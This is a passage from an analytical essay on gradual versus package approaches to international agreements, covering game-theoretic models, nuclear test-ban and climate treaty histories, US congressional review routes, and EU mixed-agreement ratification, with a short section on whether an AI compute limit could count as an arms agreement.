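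If the two sides instead move in tenths, each gives up one unit, checks that the other has done the same, and continues. If one side cheats, the other loses 1 and stops. By keeping its first unit, the cheat saves 1 but forfeits nine further exchanges that would each have gained it 1. A side therefore does better by keeping its word, as long as it expects the series to continue.

This depends on each side being able to check quickly whether the other has complied. If it takes five rounds to discover that the other side has kept its missiles, five units are at risk, and the steps are less safe than they appear. It also depends on each unit carrying a similar risk. If a state cuts a stockpile of a thousand warheads in ten equal steps, the last step may be riskier than the others, because the last hundred warheads may be the ones that deter an attack.

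The example also assumes that a tenth of the commitment has a tenth of the value. That is roughly true of tariffs, but a strait or a seat on a council may be impossible to divide.

Countries can combine the two methods by making each step a small package. For example, X and Y could carry out a tenth of issue A and a tenth of issue B each year. Each country would gain 0.2 from every step, and neither would have to trust the other with the whole bargain.

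### The last step

The method is weak at the end. At the tenth exchange, a side that keeps its last unit saves 1 and has no eleventh exchange to lose, so nothing in the series enforces the tenth. If both sides expect the tenth exchange to fail, nothing enforces the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier exchange, back to the first. Purely calculating rivals who knew exactly when the series would end would never begin.

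In practice, governments do begin, so this argument must leave something out. They may not know which step will be the last, or a breach may damage their reputation or other business they have together. For example, the countries importing textiles left almost half of their trade in these goods until the final day, 1 January 2005, but still removed the remaining quotas on schedule. The rest of the WTO package gave them a reason to, since exporters could otherwise have brought a case and retaliated against other goods.

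The economists Lockwood and Thomas model cooperation with no fixed last step in *Gradualism and irreversibility*. Two players each choose a level of cooperation and can never reduce it afterwards. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff and raises the other's. Lockwood and Thomas prove that cooperation rises gradually in the best symmetric outcome the players can sustain. When the gains change smoothly, it levels off below the point that would be best for both, however patient the players are.

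The reason is the same as in the example with ten units. A player who cannot take back past cooperation can punish cheating only by refusing to cooperate further. This threat is serious early on, when most of the gains are still to come, but near the end there is little left to withhold, so the players stop adding to their cooperation.

The shortfall may be small. In the working-paper version, Lockwood and Thomas (1999) find that as the players become very patient, their payoffs approach the best possible level without ever reaching it. The assumption that steps cannot be reversed fits demolishing a factory, which a government cannot easily restore, much better than cutting a tariff, which it can restore quickly. Where states can reverse their steps, they can punish each other more severely, and this particular limit need not apply.

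In two papers on "starting small," from 1999 and 2002, the economist Joel Watson examines a different reason for moving gradually. In his models, neither player knows whether the other wants lasting cooperation or would rather betray them, but they can let the stakes grow over time. Watson shows that two players who both want to cooperate can succeed however suspicious they are at first, provided that the stakes start low enough.

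A small first step can make cooperation worthwhile when you doubt the other side's honesty. Suppose you think there is a 40 percent chance that the other side is honest. If you cooperate fully at once, you would gain 10 with an honest partner and lose 10 with a cheat, for an average loss of 2. If you risk only one unit first, and a cheat gives itself away at that point, you would gain 10 with an honest partner and lose 1 with a cheat, for an average gain of 3.4.

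But a clever cheat would behave well until the stakes were high enough to make cheating worthwhile. So the pace matters as well as the starting point. If the stakes rise too quickly, the early steps reveal nothing about the partner. In a treaty, a government that keeps a promise to file reports has not shown much about whether it would keep a promise to scrap weapons.

These models identify conditions under which cooperation can continue through a series of steps, but none proves that a small first treaty will lead to a large commitment. They assume that the players already know cooperation would benefit them, and they treat each state as a single player, with no legislature that might change its mind halfway through.

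### Whether shallow agreements deepen

Bodansky and Diringer think that states commonly join a weak agreement, find that it works, and want a stronger one. In their account, agreements become deeper, take in more members and merge, and these changes often go together because success builds confidence in all of them. The GATT grew in all three ways and ended up stronger than the trade organisation its founders had planned, which failed when the United States refused to join.

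Some of Bodansky and Diringer's examples went backwards for a time. The European Union began moving to majority voting and then, in 1966, gave each member what amounted to a veto when that member felt very important interests were at stake. The authority of the UN Security Council rose after the Cold War and later declined. Bodansky and Diringer also rely mostly on well-known institutions that lasted, so their examples can show that growth happens but not how often.

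Downs and colleagues are much more doubtful. They measure a treaty's *depth* by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that bans something nobody was planning is therefore shallow, even if every party obeys it. They count several arms treaties as shallow, including the bans on nuclear weapons in space and on the seabed, because neither superpower had cost-effective plans for major weapons there.

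Downs and colleagues argue against relying on shallow beginnings, using a model of two countries that set tariffs on each other. Without a treaty, both charge 100 percent. Each is tempted to keep its own tariff high while the other cuts. If a treaty reduces tariffs by 5 percent, the threat of two periods without cooperation is enough to deter cheating. As the cuts become deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit. With the numbers they chose, even a threat to end cooperation forever could not deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 percent.

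The exact figures depend on those numbers, but the reasoning applies generally. A large cut needs stronger punishment for cheating than a small one, so success with a small cut does not show that countries are ready for a large one. If this is right, a series that adds duties without adding enforcement should either stall or lead to more cheating.

The treaty on oil pollution from ships seems to fit. According to research by Ronald Mitchell that Downs and colleagues discuss, tankers discharged several times the legal limit of oil for more than two decades after 1954. In 1978 governments switched to requiring special ballast tanks, and ports could refuse or detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. A day's detention cost an owner about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. The later step succeeded, apparently because it carried a better penalty and was far easier to check,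 rather than because the earlier step had taught shipowners to care.

In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) reports data on fifty environmental agreements to which the United States was a party. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, and five had provisions too vague to classify. The other ten named specific sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement. Downs and colleagues scored each agreement for enforcement and for how much behaviour had changed since its signing, and the two scores correlated at 0.74.

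Fourteen of the same fifty agreements matched a design popular among supporters of gradual growth. They invited nearly every state, asked for little at first, made decisions by near-unanimity and avoided coercion. Downs calls them "transformational" because supporters hope that taking part will transform what states want. The study compared these fourteen with seven agreements that began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement and admitted other states later.

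*The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (2000), by Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom, returns to the argument. The median agreement among the seven stricter ones was 53 percent deeper than the median transformational agreement, and almost a third of the transformational agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. The stricter agreements had also expanded their membership by an average of 308 percent, which suggests that strong enforcement had not deterred everyone from joining.

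These striking numbers support only tentative conclusions, because seven agreements is a very small group and Downs describes the scale for depth as crude. It is also much easier for a treaty to triple in size if it starts with five members than if it starts with a hundred. The difference in depth did, however, remain after controlling for size.

The comparison also doesn't cover packages, because all twenty-one agreements grew, or were meant to grow, over time. Some began wide and shallow and tried to go deeper, while others began narrow and deep and tried to add members. Downs is arguing for a different order of steps, and concedes that this order isn't always available. For example, an arms treaty that leaves out the most dangerous states may accomplish very little.

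The two sides disagree most about what makes a state change its mind. Bodansky and Diringer emphasise the trust and information that members gain by taking part. Downs thinks prices and technology matter more. North Sea states banned a polluting drilling fluid once companies had developed a water-based substitute, and satellites made arms control possible by letting each superpower count the other's missiles without visiting. Downs adds that campaigners and the press also bring information to states outside a treaty.

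That last point is weaker than it looks, because although outsiders can read the results of a monitoring network, somebody has to build it, and on acid rain a treaty supported that network. But Downs is surely right that talking often leads nowhere, as decades of negotiation over Cyprus show. The best way to decide between the two explanations is to look at series of agreements and see what changed just before the deeper steps.

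### Nuclear tests

In the 1950s, fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests alarmed people around the world. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. They got stuck on inspections, because underground explosions can look like small earthquakes. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would allow three.

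The three governments then set aside the hard part, underground testing, and in August 1963 signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect violations from a distance. It took effect that October. The treaty did a great deal for public health but did not slow the development of weapons, because the tests moved underground. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing. To win support for the treaty at home, President Kennedy had promised the military an active programme of underground testing.

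The first step may even have made the next one harder. Voters feared the fallout, and once it had largely disappeared, much of the pressure for a complete ban did too.

In 1974 the Americans and Soviets agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. By then neither side had much need for larger tests, so the treaty was shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. The United States did not ratify it until 1990, after negotiators had strengthened the rules for checking compliance. Both governments had said they would respect the limit in the meantime.

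The complete ban came in 1996, thirty-three years after the partial one. By then the Cold War had ended, Moscow and Washington had stopped testing, and scientists had become much better at detecting small explosions. India blocked the text at the disarmament conference in Geneva, where decisions needed consensus. The treaty's supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

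This allowed the treaty to be adopted despite the holdout, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states, including India, ratify it. In October 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratification, which needed a two-thirds majority. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect very small tests and worried that the United States could not be sure of its old warheads without testing them. Russia, which had ratified in 2000, withdrew its ratification in 2023.

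The Senate's refusal to approve a complete ban on nuclear tests is good evidence against the idea that early steps make later ones inevitable. The Senate had approved the treaties of 1963 and 1974, both of which named a complete ban as a goal, yet it rejected the ban itself. The ban still changed what states did, even without becoming law. The United States kept up its own halt on testing after the vote, and in the twenty-five years after 1996 only India, Pakistan and North Korea announced nuclear explosions.

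The end of the Cold War seems to explain the full test ban better than the partial ban does, given how little happened in the three decades between the two treaties. Nobody can know whether a few more months of bargaining in 1963 could have closed the gap between three inspections and seven.

### Climate agreements

Commitments in the climate treaties did not deepen steadily. When governments negotiated the 1992 convention, some wanted binding emission targets. Others preferred *pledge and review*, an idea from Japan in which each country would announce its own plans and international experts would examine them. The convention set a loose aim for rich countries and included reporting and review.

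In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, governments set targets that required industrialised countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5 percent from 1990 levels in the years 2008 to 2012. The targets were hard for some countries to meet, but Russia and Ukraine were already far below their limits because their economies had collapsed. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada left in 2011 when it was well above its target. By 2010 the protocol covered less than a third of global emissions, according to Bodansky and Diringer.

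Many governments hoped for a comprehensive, binding deal at Copenhagen in 2009. Instead, a group of leaders negotiated a short political accord among themselves, and the full conference did not formally adopt it. More than 80 countries, including every major economy, made pledges under it. In substance this was pledge and review, which governments had earlier passed over in favour of targets, now with China and the United States taking part.

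The Paris Agreement of 2015 put this approach into a treaty. Every party must submit a plan, report on its progress and replace the plan every five years with a more ambitious one. But no party has a legal duty to achieve the goals in its plan, and this also affected the dispute over whether the agreement needed the US Senate's approval. The United States has since left, rejoined and left again.

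Between 1992 and 2015, more members of the regime took on real commitments of some kind, but the targets lost most of their legal force. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half from 1990 to 2015. They have grown more slowly since, and many countries have made more ambitious pledges. But the price of solar power fell by more than half in the same decade, so it is hard to tell how much of this the agreement caused. Supporters of gradual growth can argue that the treaties helped create the market that made solar cheap. Downs could answer that governments pledged more once it cost them less.

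The Kyoto Protocol is awkward for both sides. Bodansky and Diringer partly blame a lack of trust, but Kyoto was just as much a deeper step without matching enforcement, since Canada faced no penalty for leaving. The remedy would be more time if the problem was trust and a stronger penalty if it was enforcement, and one protocol is not enough evidence to choose between them.

### What selection effects hide

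Downs and colleagues explain the general problem through the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts mistakes at concerts, finds no more than in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music.

States tend to sign treaties they expect to be able to keep, so a high rate of compliance with small steps does not show that they would comply with large ones. Even the ozone treaties may owe some of their reputation to this tendency. Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that most of the cuts in the Montreal Protocol were ones that governments were already willing to make.

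States tend to proceed in steps when they are unsure of the science or distrust each other, and to build packages when they have several issues to trade. If packages fail more often, that may be because governments attempt them on harder problems. Governments settled for the 1963 test ban and the Copenhagen pledges after failing to get something larger. Counting these as successes for the gradual method, or as evidence against packages, ignores how they came about.

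Failed attempts to build a treaty in steps are harder to see than failed packages. The Doha Round's stall is well known because ministers met in Geneva and left without an agreement. A weak convention that never leads to a protocol attracts much less notice, and some weak first steps are never signed. Anyone collecting examples of treaties made in steps will therefore tend to find the successful ones.

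The correlation between enforcement and depth might mean that enforcement makes deep cooperation possible, or that governments which already want deep cooperation are happy to add penalties they don't expect to face. Downs recognises that the ideal test would compare deep agreements that differ only in their enforcement, and that hardly any such pairs exist.

Changes within a single treaty are easier to learn from because the members and the problem stay much the same. This makes the switch from discharge limits to ballast tanks persuasive, along with the Uruguay Round members' demand for stronger dispute rules to accompany deeper commitments. Both cases support the view that deeper steps need better checking and penalties. Neither shows how often a shallow first agreement causes a deeper one, and there is no reliable figure.

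## Which steps need a vote in the United States

The Senate could reject the complete nuclear test ban in 1999 because President Clinton had asked for its consent. Presidents make most international agreements without asking for it. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020) find in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* that only about six percent of American agreements from the late 1930s to the end of the Obama administration went through the Senate as treaties. The rest were executive agreements, which are equally binding under international law.

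American lawyers use "treaty" more narrowly than the Vienna Convention does, to mean an agreement that needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The Paris climate agreement is a treaty under international law, but the administration that joined it did not consider it one under the US Constitution. This distinction matters for a commitment made in steps, because a president can send one step to the Senate and take the next one alone.

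| Route | Whose approval it needs | When Congress can see the text |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Before it binds |
| Agreement that Congress approves after the talks | Majorities of both houses | Before it binds |
| Agreement under an earlier statute | Both houses, when they passed the statute | Usually after it binds |
| Agreement under an earlier treaty | The Senate, when it approved the earlier treaty | Usually after it binds |
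| Agreement on the president's own authority | Nobody outside the executive branch | Usually after it binds |
| Non-binding commitment | Nobody outside the executive branch | When officials publish or report it |

### What each route asks of Congress

Treaties face the hardest vote because 34 senators can block one if all hundred take part. The Senate can also attach conditions to its consent that the president must respect. The House does not vote on the treaty itself, but it often votes on the laws and spending needed to carry it out. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* explains that courts will not enforce some treaty provisions until Congress passes a law to implement them. Any spending also needs an appropriation.

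A president who expects to fall short of two-thirds of the Senate can ask both houses for simple majorities instead. The North American Free Trade Agreement passed the Senate in 1993 by 61 votes to 38, five short of what a treaty would have needed. This may or may not have been weaker review, since the agreement also had to pass the House, where the vote was only 234 to 200.

Most commonly, Congress passes a statute authorising agreements on some subject before any of them has been drafted. The statute usually gives little guidance about their content, and a single vote can authorise any number of later steps. Officials can then negotiate and conclude the agreements before Congress or the public knows they exist. Congress first passed such a statute in 1792, for agreements on the exchange of mail.

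Congress used to write a veto into many of these statutes, so that one or both houses could reject an agreement before it took effect. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional. Hathaway and colleagues note that Congress then removed the veto from many statutes but left the authorisation in place. Congress can still set negotiating objectives, or require the president to report and wait, as the Congressional Research Service (2023) says it frequently does for trade.

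An earlier treaty can likewise authorise later agreements that stay within its scope. Without a statute or treaty, presidents must rely on the powers of their office, such as commanding the armed forces or recognising foreign governments. The Supreme Court has called even the long-established power to settle claims against other countries "narrow and strictly limited". But presidents have used their own authority for short-term agreements that keep a situation unchanged while talks continue, so a first step may not need a vote even when the final one does.

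Non-binding commitments have almost no such limits. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) reports that the executive branch believes it can make them on practically any topic without approval from Congress. When a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry in 2015 why the Iran nuclear deal was not a treaty, he replied, "you can't pass a treaty anymore." Barack Obama's administration sent the Senate about five treaties a year, compared with about 23 under Bill Clinton.

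### The climate vote of 1992

The climate agreements are a good test of how much one Senate vote can cover. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush asked the Senate to approve the framework convention, which set a loose emissions aim for developed countries. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked in writing whether a protocol with emission targets and timetables would come back to the Senate. The administration answered that "we would expect such a protocol to be submitted".

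*Paris Climate Promise* (Groves, 2016), testimony to a House committee by a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation, reproduces this exchange. It also quotes the Senate committee's report on the convention, in which the senators wrote that even a decision by the conference of the parties to adopt targets and timetables "would have to be submitted to the Senate".

The full Senate took up the convention on 7 October. According to the U.S. Senate's *Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992), Mitch McConnell, a Republican from Kentucky, had worried that a later administration might reinterpret the convention's loose aim as a binding target. He supported the convention after the committee's chairman, Claiborne Pell, publicly assured him that the Senate would vote on any such change.

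Supporters of stronger action were equally open about what they wanted next. Pell called for talks to begin at once on a protocol with targets, and the majority leader, George Mitchell, described the convention as "a first, small step". Joe Biden complained that it was closer to pledge and review than to a real global response. So the senators knew that the convention might lead to a larger commitment, and those who feared that commitment were counting on a vote on it first.

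The Senate did not put this into its resolution, which is a single sentence of consent with no conditions. *Cracking the American Climate Negotiators' Hidden Code* (Wirth, 2016) treats the omission as decisive. A condition in the resolution would have bound the president, but a committee's report does not have the force of law.

The Senate has properly protected a later vote on other occasions. In May 1997, for example, it approved changes to a treaty on conventional forces in Europe only on condition that President Clinton first certify that he would submit to the Senate any agreement adding parties to the 1972 treaty banning most missile defences.

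Two months later, with the Kyoto conference approaching, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel against any climate agreement that bound the United States without also committing developing countries, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Conditions Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) had recommended the resolution. A resolution of one house is not law either, but a unanimous one is hard to ignore. Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate.

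### How the Paris Agreement avoided a vote

The Obama administration did not expect a Republican Senate to consent to a new climate treaty. The climate lawyer Jacob Werksman writes that the administration therefore tried to write an agreement the executive branch could join on its own. Other governments knew this and helped. In June 2015 Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister who would chair the Paris conference, told African delegates that they had to find a formula that worked "without going to Congress", because Congress would refuse.

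Bodansky (2016) explains that a legal instrument can be binding as a whole even though some of its provisions create no obligation. The Paris Agreement, for example, requires countries to submit pledges but not to achieve them. The United States pledged to cut its emissions by 26 to 28 percent from their 2005 level by 2025.

One word almost upset this arrangement on the last day of the conference. The text that the French hosts released as final provided that developed countries "shall continue taking the lead" with absolute targets covering their whole economies, while the matching sentence for developing countries used "should". Lederman (2015), in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord*, explains that "shall" would have created a legal obligation. The American delegates apparently thought the agreement would then need approval from two-thirds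 of the Senate or from both houses of Congress.

Kerry told the French hosts that the United States could not support the agreement unless they changed the word "shall". He said that every earlier text had used different wording. The French reportedly warned that reopening the document could wreck the deal, since India and others wanted changes too. The French then accepted that somebody had made a mistake and replaced the word with "should".

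Wirth also offers an explanation from domestic law. The administration planned to meet its pledge sector by sector, using existing statutes to regulate power plants, vehicles and other sources, but no statute clearly let it guarantee a total for the entire economy. Still, Wirth thinks one could argue that the administration read the sentence too cautiously.

Obama accepted the Paris Agreement on 29 August 2016 without sending it to Congress. Members of both houses had introduced resolutions demanding that he submit it to the Senate, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change*, none went further.

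### Whether Paris needed the Senate

According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), the State Department's main argument was that the Paris Agreement gave the United States no substantive legal duties beyond those in the 1992 convention. The Senate had approved that convention, so on this argument it had already approved all of those duties.

Wirth's case for the president's power is broader. He argues that a president can make an executive agreement without the Senate if existing statutes are enough to carry it out. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases, which gave the government considerable power to reduce them. Hathaway and colleagues are more careful. They accept that Congress can authorise agreements by implication, but point out that not every statute giving the executive power over a subject can fairly count as permission to make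 international agreements about it.

Groves argues that the Paris Agreement was a treaty under the State Department's own test, which weighs eight factors, including whether an agreement affects the nation as a whole, whether it needs new legislation, how long it will last and what Congress prefers. Groves finds that most or all of them favored sending the agreement to the Senate. For instance, it had no end date, and the American pledge relied on a power-plant rule that would require every state to write its own plan.

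This list cannot settle the matter, because the department does not say how much weight each factor has. Groves also overstates the past practice. American presidents have sent many environmental agreements to the Senate, but the United States joined the Minamata Convention on mercury, adopted in 2013, by executive agreement. Congress kept its vote on the money that Paris calls on rich countries to provide, because that money needs an appropriation. Groves urged Congress to refuse the funds.

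The 1992 promise is harder to dismiss, because the administration and the committee both wrote of "targets and timetables" with no exception for non-binding ones, and the Paris pledges contain both. But McConnell's speech supports a narrower reading. He objected to treating the convention as "a binding commitment to targets and timetables", and the text he voted for already had a non-binding aim with a date. The senators seem mostly to have wanted a vote on binding limits, and Paris imposed none after the change to "should". The administration kept the promise on that reading, though an opponent might reasonably have wanted a vote on a 26 percent cut whatever its legal form.

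The Senate influenced the agreement even without voting. The European Union and Norway had declared their own targets legally binding, but the conference accepted a text that left targets non-binding, largely because 34 American senators could have kept the United States out of anything stronger. China and India had their own objections to binding targets. The cuts themselves also faced review in American courts, and in February 2016 the Supreme Court suspended the power-plant rule while opponents challenged it.

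### Leaving both agreements

The United States first left the Paris Agreement in November 2020. It rejoined in February 2021 under President Biden, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, and gave notice again when President Trump returned to office. The second departure took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2025) notification. A month later, the government also gave notice that it was leaving the framework convention. That withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations (2026), so for now the United States is still a party to the convention but not to Paris.

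Wirth warned, plausibly, that avoiding binding commitments could make American promises less durable. But the two-thirds vote of 1992 has not kept the country in the convention either. In 2020 the Justice Department claimed that the president alone decides whether to leave a treaty and that Congress cannot interfere. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* notes that neither Congress nor the courts have to accept this view. Congress has since passed a law to stop a president from unilaterally withdrawing the country from NATO.

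A future president who wanted to return to the Paris Agreement would have to rejoin the convention first, because only its members can belong to the agreement. The law professor Jean Galbraith argued in *Rejoining Treaties* (2020) that the Senate's original consent still allows a president to rejoin. If she is right, the Senate's 1992 vote could authorise rejoining the convention more than thirty-four years later, when almost none of the senators who cast it will still be in office.

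### The 1972 missile agreement

Congress has a firmer rule for weapons. Section 2573 of title 22 of the U.S. Code bars the government from taking any action under any statute that would oblige the United States to reduce or limit its "Armed Forces or armaments" in a "militarily significant manner", unless it does so through a treaty or with new legislation from Congress. The original version dates from 1961.

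The rule mattered in May 1972, when President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. One was a treaty limiting missile defences, which had no end date. The Senate approved it in August by 88 votes to 2. The other was an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range nuclear missiles for five years while the two sides negotiated a lasting treaty. Nixon sent the interim agreement to both houses, which approved it by joint resolution. A joint resolution becomes law the same way a bill does.

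Congress used the vote to influence the next step. The temporary freeze had left the Soviet Union with more launchers, and Senator Henry Jackson added a request that no future treaty leave the United States with fewer intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The two governments set equal ceilings when they agreed on the outline of a further accord in 1974, probably in part because of Jackson's amendment. This is good evidence that making a treaty in steps can strengthen the reviewers.

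The freeze expired in October 1977, before the lasting treaty was ready. Each government announced that it would keep observing the limits. Because these were statements of policy rather than legal obligations, the freeze continued without another joint resolution. The Senate never consented to the lasting treaty, signed in 1979, but both sides said they would respect it too.

Presidents can also limit weapons without negotiating. *Whither the Treaty?* (Ladha 2012) lists unilateral action as one of the four main forms of American arms control, alongside treaties, executive agreements and non-binding pledges. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons from service, a step that did not require approval from Congress. Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar cuts within days.

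The Senate and the executive branch still disagree about whether binding arms limits need a two-thirds Senate vote. The Department of Justice's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) concludes that Congress may authorise an executive agreement that substantially changes even an arms control treaty, without a separate two-thirds vote. But when the Senate approved the New START nuclear treaty in 2010, it declared that further militarily significant arms reductions should come to it only as treaties. The governing statute allows such reductions either by treaty or by an agreement that Congress authorises.

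### Whether AI would count as an armament

Suppose the United States and China agreed on a *compute threshold*, a limit on AI training stated as a total number of arithmetic operations. Whether section 2573 would apply depends on several parts of its wording.

The vote requirement covers the armed forces and armaments "of the United States". A neighbouring definition, in the U.S. Code's *Arms Control and Disarmament* chapter, refers to "armaments of all kinds", which could include new weapons. An AI system that the military uses to guide drones or break into enemy networks could well qualify. The case is much weaker for a general-purpose model that a private company trains to write software and answer questions, even if the military later buys access to it. Being useful to an army is not enough to make something an armament, since trucks and satellites would then count too.

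A limit on all training above the threshold would also apply to the Defense Department's own models, and the statute might then cover that part of the agreement. Negotiators could avoid the statute by exempting military training, but the exemption would leave out some of the systems that rivals worry about most.

The limit would also have to be "militarily significant", and the provision contains no test for this. This is a serious gap for an agreement made in steps, because if governments lowered a threshold a little every year, officials could call each reduction insignificant, and the provision does not require them to add the reductions together.

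Finally, the action must "obligate" the United States and must rest on a statute. A non-binding promise falls outside the rule, so no vote was necessary when, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A president might also claim to be acting on constitutional authority alone, and argue that the rule does not apply because it covers actions under "this chapter or any other Act".

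Congress might get a vote anyway, because the government would need the power to enforce the limit against companies. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, allows international inspectors into commercial chemical plants. The Senate consented to it, but the government also needed a separate law, passed in 1998, to apply it to American businesses. A binding agreement to inspect private data centres would probably need a similar law, unless officials could find enough authority in existing law, as the Obama administration did for climate.

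### The Iran act

In 2015 Congress passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act so that it could review a deal that would otherwise not have come before it. The interim nuclear agreement with Iran had taken effect without a vote, and the final deal was also going to be a political commitment. The act required the president to send Congress any nuclear agreement with Iran within five days of reaching it, and barred the president from lifting sanctions imposed by Congress during the review. The review period was 30 days, or 60 if the text arrived during the summer, so the final deal got 60.

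The act defined an agreement broadly, covering texts whether or not they were legally binding, along with annexes, side agreements, implementing materials and related understandings, whether the parties had already made them or would make them later. This definition suits a legislature that worries about a commitment arriving in pieces, because it requires all the pieces to be submitted together. There was still a dispute over Iran's separate arrangements with international inspectors. The administration said it did not have them, and the House voted that Obama had failed to submit everything.

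The act gave Congress much less power to refuse the Iran deal than the Senate has to refuse a treaty, which fails unless two-thirds of the Senate supports it. The deal would go ahead unless both houses passed a resolution against it, and if Obama vetoed that resolution, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house.

In September 2015, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution disapproving the Iran nuclear deal, two short of the 60 needed. The House rejected a resolution approving the deal by 269 to 162. With those votes, the deal would have failed as a treaty, and also as an agreement that needed ordinary majorities. It survived because the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act let it proceed unless opponents assembled the votes to block it. This is weaker review than requiring Congress to approve a deal, but without the act Congress would have had no formal review period.

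### What Congress learns afterwards

For most executive agreements, Congress has accepted a report instead of a vote. The Case Act of 1972 required the State Department to send Congress nearly every binding agreement other than a treaty within sixty days after it took effect. To find out whether this worked, Hathaway and colleagues obtained, after a lawsuit, 5,689 of the cover memos that went to Congress with agreements between January 1989 and January 2017, and compared them with three databases of agreements.

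They found no memo for 2,361 of 8,050 agreements, or 29 percent. The share was 17 percent for defence, 45 percent for finance, trade and investment, and 49 percent for law enforcement. One of the missing memos was for the 2014 security agreement under which nearly 10,000 American troops stayed in Afghanistan.

These figures don't prove that Congress never received the agreements. The State Department had misfiled some memos, including the one on Afghanistan. The US trade office uses its own procedure, and some texts went to Congress early without a memo. Many executive agreements are also routine, so a missing report is often harmless. But lawyers at the department told the researchers they trusted a private company's database more than the government's own, which held only 31 percent of the agreements in the memos.

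Hathaway and colleagues judged that fewer than half of the memos cited a law or other source that clearly and expressly allowed the agreement. Almost a fifth cited nothing that supported it. Officials may sometimes have had a good legal basis and cited it badly. But no court routinely checks these agreements, so if an official wrongly believes that an old statute authorises a new step, there may be nobody to correct the mistake.

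Until recently, non-binding agreements did not have to be reported to Congress. Bradley and colleagues sent requests to more than twenty federal agencies, sued three departments, interviewed officials and searched public records. They collected more than three thousand joint statements and formal non-binding agreements, but the true number may be much higher because nobody in the government had kept a central record. They conclude that most of the important agreements of the three preceding administrations were non-binding.

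In December 2022 Congress passed a reform that took effect in September 2023. The State Department must now send it new agreements every month, with a statement of the legal authority for each, and must publish most of them. The reform also covers non-binding texts that could significantly affect foreign policy, or that the leaders of the foreign affairs committees ask about in writing. It does not give members the power to reject an agreement, but they can hold hearings, withhold money or pass a law like the Iran act soon after learning of one.

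Bradley and colleagues still see substantial gaps, including an exception for non-binding texts that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. An informal understanding between two militaries about AI in weapons could therefore stay off the list.

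## Splitting a treaty to change who must approve it in Europe

An American president largely determines who reviews an agreement by choosing its legal form, whereas in the European Union the reviewer depends more on the agreement's subject. The 27 member states have given the EU sole power over trade policy, so it can make a trade agreement without them as separate parties, but they have kept a share of the power over many other subjects. An agreement that covers both trade and any of these subjects is normally a *mixed agreement*. The EU and its member states are all parties to it, so each member state must also ratify it.

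If negotiators split a mixed agreement into a trade text and a text on everything else, national parliaments lose their vote on ratifying the trade text, even if its wording stays the same.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, negotiates the agreement. Ministers from the national governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, decide whether to sign it. The directly elected European Parliament must then consent before the Council can conclude the agreement, which means ratifying it on the EU's behalf.

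| Type of agreement | Governments in the Council | European Parliament | Member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU-only trade agreement | Qualified majority | Must consent | Do not ratify |
| Mixed agreement | Usually a qualified majority | Must consent | All must ratify |
| Mixed association agreement | Unanimity | Must consent | All must ratify |

A qualified majority requires 15 governments that represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population, so even a large country can be outvoted. When every member state has to agree, any one of them, however small, can block the deal.

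### Canada, Singapore and Chile

The mixed route can be slow. By December 2024, only 17 of the 27 member states had ratified the trade agreement with Canada, according to Grieger (2024), *Ratification scenarios for the EU‑Mercosur agreement*, a paper for the European Parliament's research service. The Commission and the member states had disagreed about whether the agreement with Canada had to be mixed, and the Commission gave way because it wanted the agreement to start applying soon.

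Most of the Canada agreement has applied provisionally since September 2017. Cyprus's parliament voted against it in 2020 and the French Senate did the same in 2024, but trade continued on the new terms because neither government told the EU that ratification had permanently failed. A national parliament can therefore delay full ratification of a mixed agreement for years without stopping the part that matters most to exporters.

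In May 2017 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, clarified which subjects need the member states' approval. The Commission had asked it about a trade agreement with Singapore, and in Opinion 2/15 the Court put almost everything in the agreement under the EU's sole power. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *New approach on negotiating and concluding EU trade agreements adopted by Council* lists the two exceptions: foreign investment that does not bring control of a company, such as buying a few shares, and the system that lets investors bring claims against governments.

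This showed the Commission how to avoid national ratification of a trade agreement. In 2018 it moved Singapore's investment rules into a separate mixed agreement, and the trade agreement took effect the following year with EU approval alone. National parliaments kept their vote on the subjects that the Court had said were partly under national authority.

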